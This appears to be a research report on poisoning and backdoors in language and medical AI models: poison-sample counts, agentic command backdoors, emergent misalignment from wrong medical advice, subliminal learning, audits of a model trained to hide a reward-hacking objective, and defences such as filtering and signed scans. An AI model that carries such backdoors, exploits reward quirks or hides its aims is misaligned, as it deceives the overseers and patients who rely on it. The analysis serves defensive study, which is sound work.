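In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus, which taught the model to write gibberish after a particular phrase. This behaviour does little harm, and according to Anthropic, the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training.

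A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably work on any model, but 250 worked on all of them. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The team found the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained the cue. Raising the number of clean examples in fine-tuning from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the model complied with those requests.

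Earlier researchers often assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. The table compares that assumption with a fixed count of 250 records.

| Records in the corpus | Share that 250 records make up | Records in a 0.1% share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 100,000 |

Compared with what the older assumption implies, the attacker would need 1/400 as many records in the largest corpus and 25 times as many in the smallest, which is typical of a single hospital's project.

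### Why a rare cue escapes dilution

If *k* poisoned records and *n* honest records fit the same description, a model will learn to give the false answer a probability of roughly *k*/(*k* + *n*) in such cases. If a corpus contains 250 false records about diabetes and 100,000 honest ones, that probability is about 0.25%. With 100 times as many honest records and the same 250 false ones, it would fall to 0.0025%. For a rare disease with only 50 honest records, 250 false ones would raise it to 83%.

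If a cue appears only in poisoned records, *n* is zero and the poisoned share of records containing the cue is 100%, however large the corpus grows. The false medical articles that had an effect at 0.001% of a web corpus contained no such cue, but the corpus may have had little other text on some of their topics.

This ratio doesn't explain why 100 documents were too few. Each poisoned document changes the model's weights only slightly. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of these changes, one after another, to learn the behaviour.

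When poisoned data contains no rare cue, its effect does seem to grow with its share of the corpus. In the smallest model that Graf and colleagues tested, for example, the planted preference for one company over another grew with each tenfold increase in the amount of poisoned data.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how random poison affects a model's general ability to predict clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to *εᵃ*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the training data. In the simplest theory *a* is 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In the experiments *a* was not a whole number and varied with the model's size and training time, but the damage still shrank as the poisoned share fell.

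Most of the false records in hospital and insurance data have no rare cue, so adding more records should dilute them, provided the new records are accurate. Pooling data from ten insurers that all exaggerate the same diagnosis does not lower the share of false codes for that diagnosis.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model had written the lists while instructed to answer only in German, and every request for a list contained the name Michael. A model can pick up a trait from a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated output, but the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, all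 from requests that contained a different name or no name, the model gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

The team saw a similar effect in a classifier of handwritten digits whose training data included 500 mislabelled digits that carried a small mark. At first the mark fooled the classifier on 9.8% of digits of other kinds. This rose to 60.5% once the training data also included 9,000 unmarked, correctly labelled digits.

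Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave two possible causes for the odd behaviour, the task and the cue. The task is the more prominent of the two, so the model attributes the behaviour to it. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves only the cue. In the team's simplified formula, the strength of the backdoor is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*k* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*)).

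Here *k* is the number of poisoned examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the two resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the poisoned behavior to the task and to the cue, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With only 100 poisoned examples, *L* cannot exceed about 6%, so the formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the real experiment, that minimum was about 500 among 100,000.

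The effect weakened again once there was so much clean data that the average batch, a group of examples the model processes together, contained less than one poisoned example. Apart from the digit classifier, these results come from fine-tuning two small language models, so they may not carry over to pretraining.

They still suggest a problem for anyone who pools hospital data. A developer could test one hospital's data by itself, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing it with data from other hospitals. This might happen even without an attacker. If a clinic exaggerated its diagnoses and used a distinctive note template, the model could learn to exaggerate only when it saw that template, because other clinics' notes would lack both the template and the exaggeration. Nobody seems to have tested this on medical records.

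### More complex behaviour needs more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent respond to a cue by carrying out a harmful command on the user's computer, which is harder than teaching a model to produce gibberish. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the largest model carried out the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The backdoor survived all the later training on clean data. Ordinary tests did not reveal it, as the poisoned models scored 58.5% on average and the clean one 58.3%.

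That dose was about 500,000 documents. The team also tried smaller doses with a different cue, which had worked on 20.0% of prompts at a dose of 0.1%. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish experiment needed, it worked on 1.4%. Each result comes from a single run. Because the corpus was always the same size, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. It is still a good reason not to apply the figure of 250 to every kind of attack.

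### Backdoors in medical models

A wrong diagnosis may be easier to teach than a command, since the model only has to swap one label for another. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, trained a small network to recognise pneumonia in 4,708 chest X-rays. When 1% of them (about 47) were poisoned, the cue made the network give the attacker's label to 98.9% of the test images that should have had the other label. Ordinary accuracy was 86.9%, against 86.6% for a clean model. With 10% poisoned, accuracy averaged 75.6% and varied widely between runs, so a held-out test might have revealed that attack. The images were only 28 pixels wide, far smaller than those radiologists read.

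Hospital records are vulnerable too. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, poisoned less than 5% of the data in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Their backdoor changed predictions of whether a patient would die and worked 97% of the time on average across three types of model. *BadCLM* (2024) describes a similar attack on a clinical language model. The attack succeeded 90.3% of the time, while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 89%.

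*SoK* (2024), a review of security in health-care AI, reports another test on MIMIC-III in which the attack became more successful as the share of poisoned records rose. The dataset stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned records rose too. None of these medical experiments appears to have kept that number fixed while enlarging the dataset, so the central finding of Souly and colleagues is still untested on patient records.

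A test set held out from the same data would include some of the poisoned records, so a model would score higher for having learned the backdoor, as it does for learning other false labels.

### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI, whatever the size of the dataset. In the studies they summarise, attacks typically succeed at least 60% of the time.

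These are real measurements, but few come from medicine. The figures listed under medical imaging come largely from collections of everyday photographs, and those under clinical documentation from standard language tasks. Tamang's result with 47 images also shows that 100 is not a minimum.

The claim about dataset size has weaker support than the review implies. It relies heavily on Souly and colleagues, who write that none of the earlier studies they discuss on poisoning after pretraining had tested how the mix of clean and poisoned data affects an attack's success. The review takes figures from at least two of those studies. In one, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the human ratings used to train a chatbot. Abtahi and colleagues cite that study for attacks that succeed with less than 1% of the data, while Clarke and colleagues cite it for a backdoor that failed below about 5%.

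Abtahi and colleagues also point out that a model usually trains on its data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples amount to 750 to 1,250 exposures. But the clean records are repeated just as often. The repetition helps a backdoor with a rare cue, because no clean record contradicts it, but doesn't help a false pattern that clean records contradict.

This matters for their opening scenario, in which 250 to 300 poisoned images in a collection of a million make a model miss pneumonia in one demographic group. Membership of a demographic group is not a rare cue. If the group has 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia images, 250 false ones would be less than 5% of the group's pneumonia images, and the model would probably still recognise the disease.

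### Eight scenarios and no incidents

The paper has eight such scenarios, including biased organ allocation and a poisoned commercial model that spreads to 50 to 200 institutions. The authors graded their confidence as "medium" for five scenarios, meaning that studies in related fields support them, and "low" for the other three. None got "high", the grade for scenarios with direct support from research relevant to health care.

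In one low-confidence scenario, a few hundred people book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite prepared histories, which AI scribes write into their records. Hospitals later train models on those records. An ordinary fraud check would find nothing because the visits would be genuine and the bills accurate. The paper calls the idea unprecedented. The scheme would require hundreds of people to keep a secret, and any normal test results from their visits would appear in the same records as the invented symptoms.

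The detection times are the authors' own estimates, which they say come from expert judgement. They expect most attacks to go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, but elsewhere the paper gives a range of 6 to 24 months, and three to five years for organ allocation. Detection times can't be measured without a known case, and there doesn't appear to be one. Farhad Abtahi answered no when asked in Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) whether such attacks are happening now.

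### Insiders and stolen accounts

Anthropic argues that getting any chosen text into a company's training data has always been harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. In a hospital, many people can get text into a model's training data as part of their job. Abtahi and colleagues assume an attacker who can add or change records but has no access to the model's code or the computers that train it. Pathology staff and data analysts fit this description, as do the technicians and coordinators in the paper's scenarios.

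An outsider with a stolen password has the same access. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) examined 44 hacking groups, malicious programs and campaigns known to target health care, and found that 12 used valid accounts. Such intruders look like ordinary staff in the logs. These were conventional intrusions, however, and Rahi and colleagues note that threat models for clinical AI rest mainly on laboratory demonstrations.

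Someone who can add false records to a hospital's system may still fail to get them into the training data. For example, the filters on Epic's Cosmos data would drop an invented patient with a single visit. Public datasets may have no such barrier, since anyone can upload a table to Kaggle.

### Why federated learning hides the source

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model. The hospital trains it on its own patients' records and sends back the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes from all the hospitals and starts another round. This protects patients' privacy, but nobody outside a hospital sees the records that caused a particular change.

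Abtahi and colleagues give an example in which 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 records each, and 250 of one hospital's records are poisoned. The poisoned records make up 0.025% of the combined data but 1.25% of that hospital's own, so the hospital has the best chance of noticing them, though the attacker may also work there.

The server can try to discard changes that look unusual. Abtahi and colleagues cite studies in which attackers got past such filters by keeping their changes within the normal range. A strict filter could also exclude an honest cancer centre because its patients differ from those at other hospitals. Once the server has averaged the changes, it is very hard to tell which hospital's changes caused an error, especially if privacy protections prevent the server from inspecting individual contributions.

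### Whether privacy law prevents detection

Abtahi and colleagues say that privacy laws, HIPAA in the US and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the EU, hinder comparisons across patients. Hospitals can need ethics approval, data agreements or a documented legal basis for such comparisons, and the authors say most hospitals avoid large searches for anomalies in identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

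But the paper acknowledges that both laws allow some processing for health-care operations or security, and it calls the difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". Medicare already compares claims across millions of patients, and such comparisons exposed the catheter bills. An analyst can also do many searches for poisoned records without identifying anyone, by looking for suspicious patterns. The law is a bigger obstacle when somebody then has to check a suspicious record with the patient.

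### Filtering the training data

Anthropic points out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned records before the developer, who can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A small set of poisoned records can outweigh a large clean corpus only if they push the model in the same direction, so at least some of them must share a pattern that a filter could look for, according to *TraceGuard* (2026).

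A filter can stop an attack without finding every poisoned record. In the gibberish experiment, removing 150 of the 250 documents would have left 100, which was too few to work. But if an attacker had inserted 2,500, a filter that caught 90% of them would still have left 250, which was enough.

Tamang tested two established filters that examine how a trained network responds internally to each training image. One sorts the images under each label into two clusters and flags the smaller cluster if it contains no more than 35% of that label's images. On the chest X-rays, this filter caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and raised no false alarms on clean data.

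The same filter flagged none of the 50,000 images in a collection of everyday photographs in any of five runs, even though 10% were poisoned and the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang attributes this to the 35% limit. The collection has ten equally common labels, so when the poisoned images were all moved under one label, they made up half of the images there and no longer looked like a minority. The other filter did barely better than chance.

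An attacker who inserted only 250 records in a million would not run into that limit. But those records would make up only 0.025% of the data, and Tamang tested no share below 1%, so the good result on X-rays may not apply either.

People cannot reliably spot subtle poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of images that an attacker had slightly altered without changing the label. Their own filter compares each training image with a few that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. Against attacks aimed at a single image, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The team tested it only on everyday images. A hospital would also need some confirmed examples of poison, and no hospital is known to have any.

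### Comparing models

A developer can also look for poison by comparing finished models. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an inspecting authority compares a suspect model with two pools of its own models, one clean and one deliberately poisoned. The largest experiment used 50 models in each pool, again with everyday images. Training 100 versions of a large medical model would be very expensive.

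Abtahi and colleagues propose a cheaper comparison, called MEDLEY, in which several different models assess the same patient and clinicians review the cases where the models disagree. Nobody has tested it as a defence against poisoning, and Abtahi and colleagues have not worked out its cost or how many alerts it would produce.

Alerts for ordinary disagreements between the models could far outnumber those caused by a backdoor. If the models disagree on 3% of a million scans for ordinary reasons, and a backdoor's cue appears in 100 scans, reviewers will have about 30,000 ordinary disagreements to check and at most 100 caused by the backdoor. The authors therefore want hospitals to watch for changes in the pattern of disagreement, such as a sudden rise in one group of patients. The models would also have to be trained on separate data, because two products built on the same poisoned model could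 give the same wrong answer.

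## Models trained on wrong medical advice, and whether tests notice

Training on bad examples can change a model in ways nobody planned, unlike a backdoor, which makes a model do something an attacker chose in advance. In 2025, researchers found that language models fine-tuned on wrong medical advice also gave malicious or unethical answers to questions about other subjects. They call this emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues had found it first, in a model fine-tuned to write insecure code.

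### Six thousand wrong answers

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the main experiments, run by researchers at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot.

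The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The models trained on correct advice passed. Every set of wrong advice caused substantial misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

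Ten of the 44 questions were about health, though, so a model trained on wrong health advice may answer those badly only because it was trained to. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) raises the same problem with a popular set of eight test questions. One asks how to make a quick buck, which is related to what a model trained on risky financial advice was taught.

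Edward Turner and colleagues used the same eight questions in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which showed that much smaller models could be affected too. Their AI-written training sets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues, models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent.

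Later tests found somewhat lower rates of misalignment from wrong medical advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on such advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time when asked 168 questions from outside the training fields. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of 21.7% for a Qwen2.5 model. Wrong financial advice caused more misalignment than wrong medical advice in the first study, but less in the second.

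### How much of the advice has to be wrong

A training set would rarely consist entirely of wrong answers, so Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the advice (1,500 examples) was wrong. With code, it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure.

Far fewer wrong examples can make a model misaligned if it sees no correct ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Training on only 295 of these examples (5%) had about the same effect. But when Wang and colleagues mixed 300 pieces of wrong health advice with 5,700 correct ones, they found no misalignment on their test. The models and subjects differ, but correct examples seem to protect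 against misalignment, although they do not protect against a backdoor with a rare cue.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that mixing in harmless training data can hide misalignment, so a model passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a question resembles the bad part of its training data. The clearest medical figures come from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a cue. Without the cue, at most 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. With it, the rate was 18.5% to 22.8%, and the amount of harmless data made little difference.

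When only some of the wrong examples are found, correcting them probably works better than deleting them. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary conversation. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct ones cut misalignment by about a third, while deleting the same answers had little measurable effect. In patient records, correcting a doubtful diagnosis is harder than deleting it because it requires finding out what was wrong with the patient.

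### A warning inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to ideas a person can recognise. One feature became more active in all the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature.

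The team proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens the malicious characters because imitating them makes wrong advice more likely. These characters also have views on crime and power, which the model picks up along with the bad advice. When the team strengthened the feature in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned. Weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

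The feature gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test. When only 5% of the health advice was wrong, the feature had already risen substantially, but the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

It is less clear what a developer should do about such a warning, since a model that behaves well despite a raised feature might never misbehave. But another of the team's experiments suggests taking the warning seriously. GPT-4o models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also had a raised feature and scored 0% on the 44 questions, but other tests showed that they had become more deceptive.

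The team also had an advantage most auditors would lack, because it found the feature by comparing models it already knew were misaligned. Even without the test questions, it was among the 100 features that rose most, but someone would still have had to recognise which of them mattered.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tracked another internal signal, sudden changes of direction in a model's weights during training. Earlier work had linked these changes to misalignment, but the study found that they did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

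### Attempts to repeat the result

The largest replication supports the medical result more strongly than the original result about code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Training on insecure code consistently misaligned only two, both very large. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12, though many of the test questions were about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training data. Seven of the 12 also scored worse on a separate test of truthfulness.

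When models were trained to write insecure code, stopping the training early usually prevented misalignment, because they had learned the task before they became misaligned. Models trained on wrong medical advice became misaligned when they were on average only 39% of the way to learning the task, so stopping early enough to prevent misalignment would also have kept them from fully learning it.

The exact rates are not very reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions, which gave a misalignment rate of 20%, because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rate also depends on which AI model grades the answers and on its threshold for counting one as misaligned. They also note that two models with the same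 rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

Repairing a misaligned model may be harder than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with only 120 examples of good code. Rao and colleagues at first got a similar result with 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made them equally long, the quick recovery largely disappeared.

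GPT-4o came out in 2024, and there don't appear to be any public results for the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Someone reading the training data could at least have found the wrong medical advice. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, where reading the data would not help. *Nature* published their work in 2026.

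van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) explain the method in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The researchers first give one model, the teacher, a trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency towards misalignment. The teacher then writes something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait, and a second model, the student, trains on the rest. The student often picks up the trait anyway. A control student trained on lists from an ordinary model does not.

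The effect can be very large. When van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Qwen model and politicians instead of owls, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78%. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. For some animals, students named the animal less often when their teacher favoured it.

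The usual explanation depends on the two models starting with the same weights. Training the teacher to favor owls changes its weights, which slightly alters everything it writes, including numbers. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to reproduce those numbers tends to change its weights in the same direction. The numbers have no such connection with owls in a model with different weights.

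Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using many small models with known histories. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and measured the increase in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical increase among them (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
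| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

So the effect can occur without a shared starting model, but it is much weaker. Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher passed a preference for cats to a Qwen student, which then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same million lists named cats in a few percent of its answers.

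*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference, using a more recent model, Qwen3.6. The teacher had learned to count letters in words. A student trained on the teacher's answers to other questions improved from about 27% to 59.8% at counting letters. Nemotron, a student model from another company, Nvidia, did not improve, although it could learn the skill when taught directly.

The effect seems to be real but easily disrupted, though researchers disagree about how robust it is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that came before each question. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with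 the instructions used in training but 12.9% of the time without them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while training all the weights, though in a far smaller model.

### Checking AI-written notes one by one

A hospital that wants to train a model on AI-written notes might have a clinician read each one and reject those with mistakes. That would catch an invented examination, but not a trait the model could learn from a pattern across thousands of individually accurate notes.

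Comparing whole collections might work better. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell number lists written by a teacher with a trait from lists written by an ordinary model. Its AUC was 0.53, which is useless for judging a single list. But given 10,000 separate pairs, each with one list of each kind, it would correctly identify the teacher's list in about 5,300. Guessing would get about 5,000 right and would almost never reach 5,300. To use this method, a hospital would need a comparable set of notes from a version of the AI model known to be sound, which it is unlikely to have.

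The risk of subliminal learning is greatest for a company that improves its AI scribe by training it on notes the same scribe drafted. Jeong and colleagues did something close to this when they trained small models on corrected versions of the models' own summaries. The risk is probably much smaller for a hospital that trains a model from scratch on notes drafted by somebody else's AI scribe, because the effect is much weaker when the two models don't share a starting model. False codes entered by a dishonest clinic carry no hidden trait of this kind, because no AI model wrote them.

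Clinical notes are also written in ordinary language, which may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and Tang and colleagues both cite experiments in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered text. Filtered text can still contain hints of a preference, so this may be a different effect from the one seen with numbers. Nobody seems to have tried either kind of experiment with clinical notes, where a doctor's edits might weaken any pattern.

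### Four teams and a hidden objective

Reading the data one record at a time can miss a problem, and the alternative is to examine the finished model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well this works by training a model with a secret aim and asking four teams to find it.

The secret concerned reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers trained the chatbot on invented documents describing 52 quirks of these programs, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit the quirks and to hide that it was doing so.

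Marks and colleagues reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Some used sparse autoencoders and traced the behaviour back to the training data, as Wang and colleagues describe. All three successful teams had access to that data, and the team that failed did not. Four teams are too few to measure how much the data helped, since they may also have differed in skill and tools.

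An audit is difficult without the training data. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the chatbot from an open model. After they trained it to hide its objective, questioning almost never revealed it. They found an internal feature that became active when the chatbot exploited the quirks, but they don't know whether it would have helped a team that didn't know what to look for.

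For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, such as flattering users or inventing loyalties to a country, and had an AI agent investigate each model with different tools. The agent could make ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text rather than in a conversation format. Tools for inspecting the models' internals did worse than this, and sparse autoencoders helped very little.

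Human review can still add to automated auditing. In a separate test by Anthropic, an automated auditor working alone identified only one of three models trained to commit sabotage. A person who read the most suspicious transcripts supplied the evidence against the other two.

A hospital that buys a medical model can usually question the model but not see its training data, like the team that failed in Anthropic's experiment. The developer has the data, but that may help less than it did in the experiment, where the documents described the quirks in plain English. A false diagnosis code in a corpus of insurance claims looks exactly like a true one.

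### From wrong advice to false records

None of these experiments used patient records, and there are good reasons to doubt that fraud in records would have the same effect. One is that false information probably makes up a smaller share of records. It took 25% wrong health advice to misalign GPT-4o, and every wrong answer was deliberate. The false catheter bills of 2023, an extreme case, came to nearly 1% of traditional Medicare spending. Errors are more common in AI-drafted notes, but most of a note with an error may still be correct.

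The form of the data matters too. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the individual words in bad medical advice that cause misalignment. In a Llama model, the most influential words were more often expressions of unwarranted certainty than medical terms. Excluding the most influential words from training reduced misalignment to less than a twentieth of its previous level. Epic's Curiosity learns from sequences of codes and test results, and a diagnosis code can't express unwarranted certainty. The model also doesn't hold conversations, so it can't show misalignment by recommending a crime such as bank robbery.

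Many people would expect ordinary errors to stay local, so that a model trained on false heart failure codes gets heart failure wrong and is otherwise unaffected. Upcoding fits this view, since a model trained on inflated codes simply learns the inflated rate. The best experimental evidence comes from an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mistakes that people had made naturally, including 5,039 poor answers to maths problems and 6,000 pieces of vulnerable code. As long as the models remained coherent, less than 1% of their answers were misaligned.

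The team had also trained GPT-4o on wrong maths answers that an AI model had written on purpose, and those did cause misalignment. Wrong answers alone are apparently not enough to cause it. The deliberate errors may have shared something that the natural ones lacked, such as the manner of someone who knows the right answer and gives another. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two sets also differed in style and difficulty. Some of the models trained on human data did give misaligned answers once they became slightly incoherent.

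This evidence is reassuring about clerical errors but less so about fraud, which is deliberate and often follows a pattern. A model trained only on codes probably couldn't detect the intent behind them. A chatbot fine-tuned on notes from a clinic that systematically invented symptoms to justify its bills would be more like the models in the experiments, particularly if those notes made up much of the training set.

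No published experiment seems to have tested such a case. A team could take a set of accurate notes, add unsupported diagnoses to 1%, 5% and 25% of them, and fine-tune a separate copy of a chatbot on each version. It would then need to ask each copy questions outside medicine, both in ordinary wording and in the format of the notes, because misalignment may appear only when the prompt contains a cue such as that format. Medical exam questions would be a poor substitute because poisoned models have passed them before.

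## Tracing a record's origin: technical marks and legal duties

Looking for false data in finished records or models is slow and unreliable. It would be easier if each record came with a trustworthy account of its origin. Engineers have designed several ways to attach one, and the EU and the US have both written rules about the origin of training data. But hospitals seem to make little use of these methods, and the most relevant rules either don't apply yet or are about to end.

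### How a scanner signs a file

A digital signature starts with a fingerprint, a number that software computes from the contents of a file. For example, an image of four pixels might have brightness values of 100, 103, 98 and 101. A toy rule multiplies each value by its position, adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The sum is 100 + 206 + 294 + 404 = 1,004, so the fingerprint is the remainder, 34. Changing the third pixel from 98 to 99 changes the fingerprint to 37.

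The scanner then signs the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number stored in the machine. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, uses a method called RSA. In a toy version, the private key is 103, the matching public key is 7, and calculations with either key keep only the remainder after dividing by 143. The scanner raises the fingerprint, 34, to the power of 103 and stores the remainder, 122, in the file as the signature.

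Years later, a developer can check the file with the public key. Raising 122 to the power of 7 gives a remainder of 34, the fingerprint that the scanner signed. The developer then recomputes the fingerprint from the pixels. A result of 34 means the image is unchanged, and 37 means somebody has altered it. A forger would need a new signature for 37 and can't make one without the private key.

About one altered image in 97 would match the toy fingerprint by chance. Real signatures use far larger numbers. SHA-256, a common method, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints.

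The developer also has to know who owns the key used for each signature. Under DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), each signature comes with a certificate that names the device or manufacturer that owns the key. Each site sets its own policy for issuing and checking certificates. That may be enough inside one hospital, but a developer who pools scans from 300 hospitals would have to decide whether to trust each hospital's policy.

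### What happens when a scan is stripped and resized

A signature stops matching after any change to the signed content, even a legitimate one. Suppose a hospital removes the identifying details from a signed X-ray and sends it to a research archive, which shrinks it by averaging neighbouring pixels. The four-pixel image becomes two pixels of 102 and 100, and the toy fingerprint falls to 11. The scanner's signature still gives 34, so the check fails even though nobody tampered with the image.

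To preserve the history, someone has to sign a new entry at each step. The entry records what the step did and the fingerprints of the input and output files.

| Step | Who signs | Fingerprint in | Fingerprint out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the X-ray | Scanner | None | A |
| Remove identifying details | Hospital | A | B |
| Shrink the image | Archive | B | C |

The developer receives only the final file. It can use the entries to confirm that the file's fingerprint is C, that the archive linked C to B, and that the hospital linked B to A. But without the earlier files, it has to trust what the hospital and the archive say they did to the image. A dishonest archive could add a tumour while shrinking the image and then sign the result. The hospital could expose this later by looking up the original under fingerprint A and comparing the two images.

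The same link creates a privacy risk, because anyone who holds the original could use fingerprint A to identify the patient. An archive under strict rules, such as Japan's ban on restoring anonymised data, might have to leave that fingerprint out.

Removing identifying details can also remove the marks that show a record's origin. By default, DICOM's de-identification rules require software to delete all private attributes, which are fields that a manufacturer has defined for its own use. A hospital can choose an option that keeps the ones known to be safe. Without that option, the software would delete any scan history that a manufacturer had stored in these fields.

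Converting the format causes a similar problem. A CT scan may consist of 300 slice files, each with its own signature. Engineers often merge them into one three-dimensional grid for training, and none of the signatures is valid for the new file.

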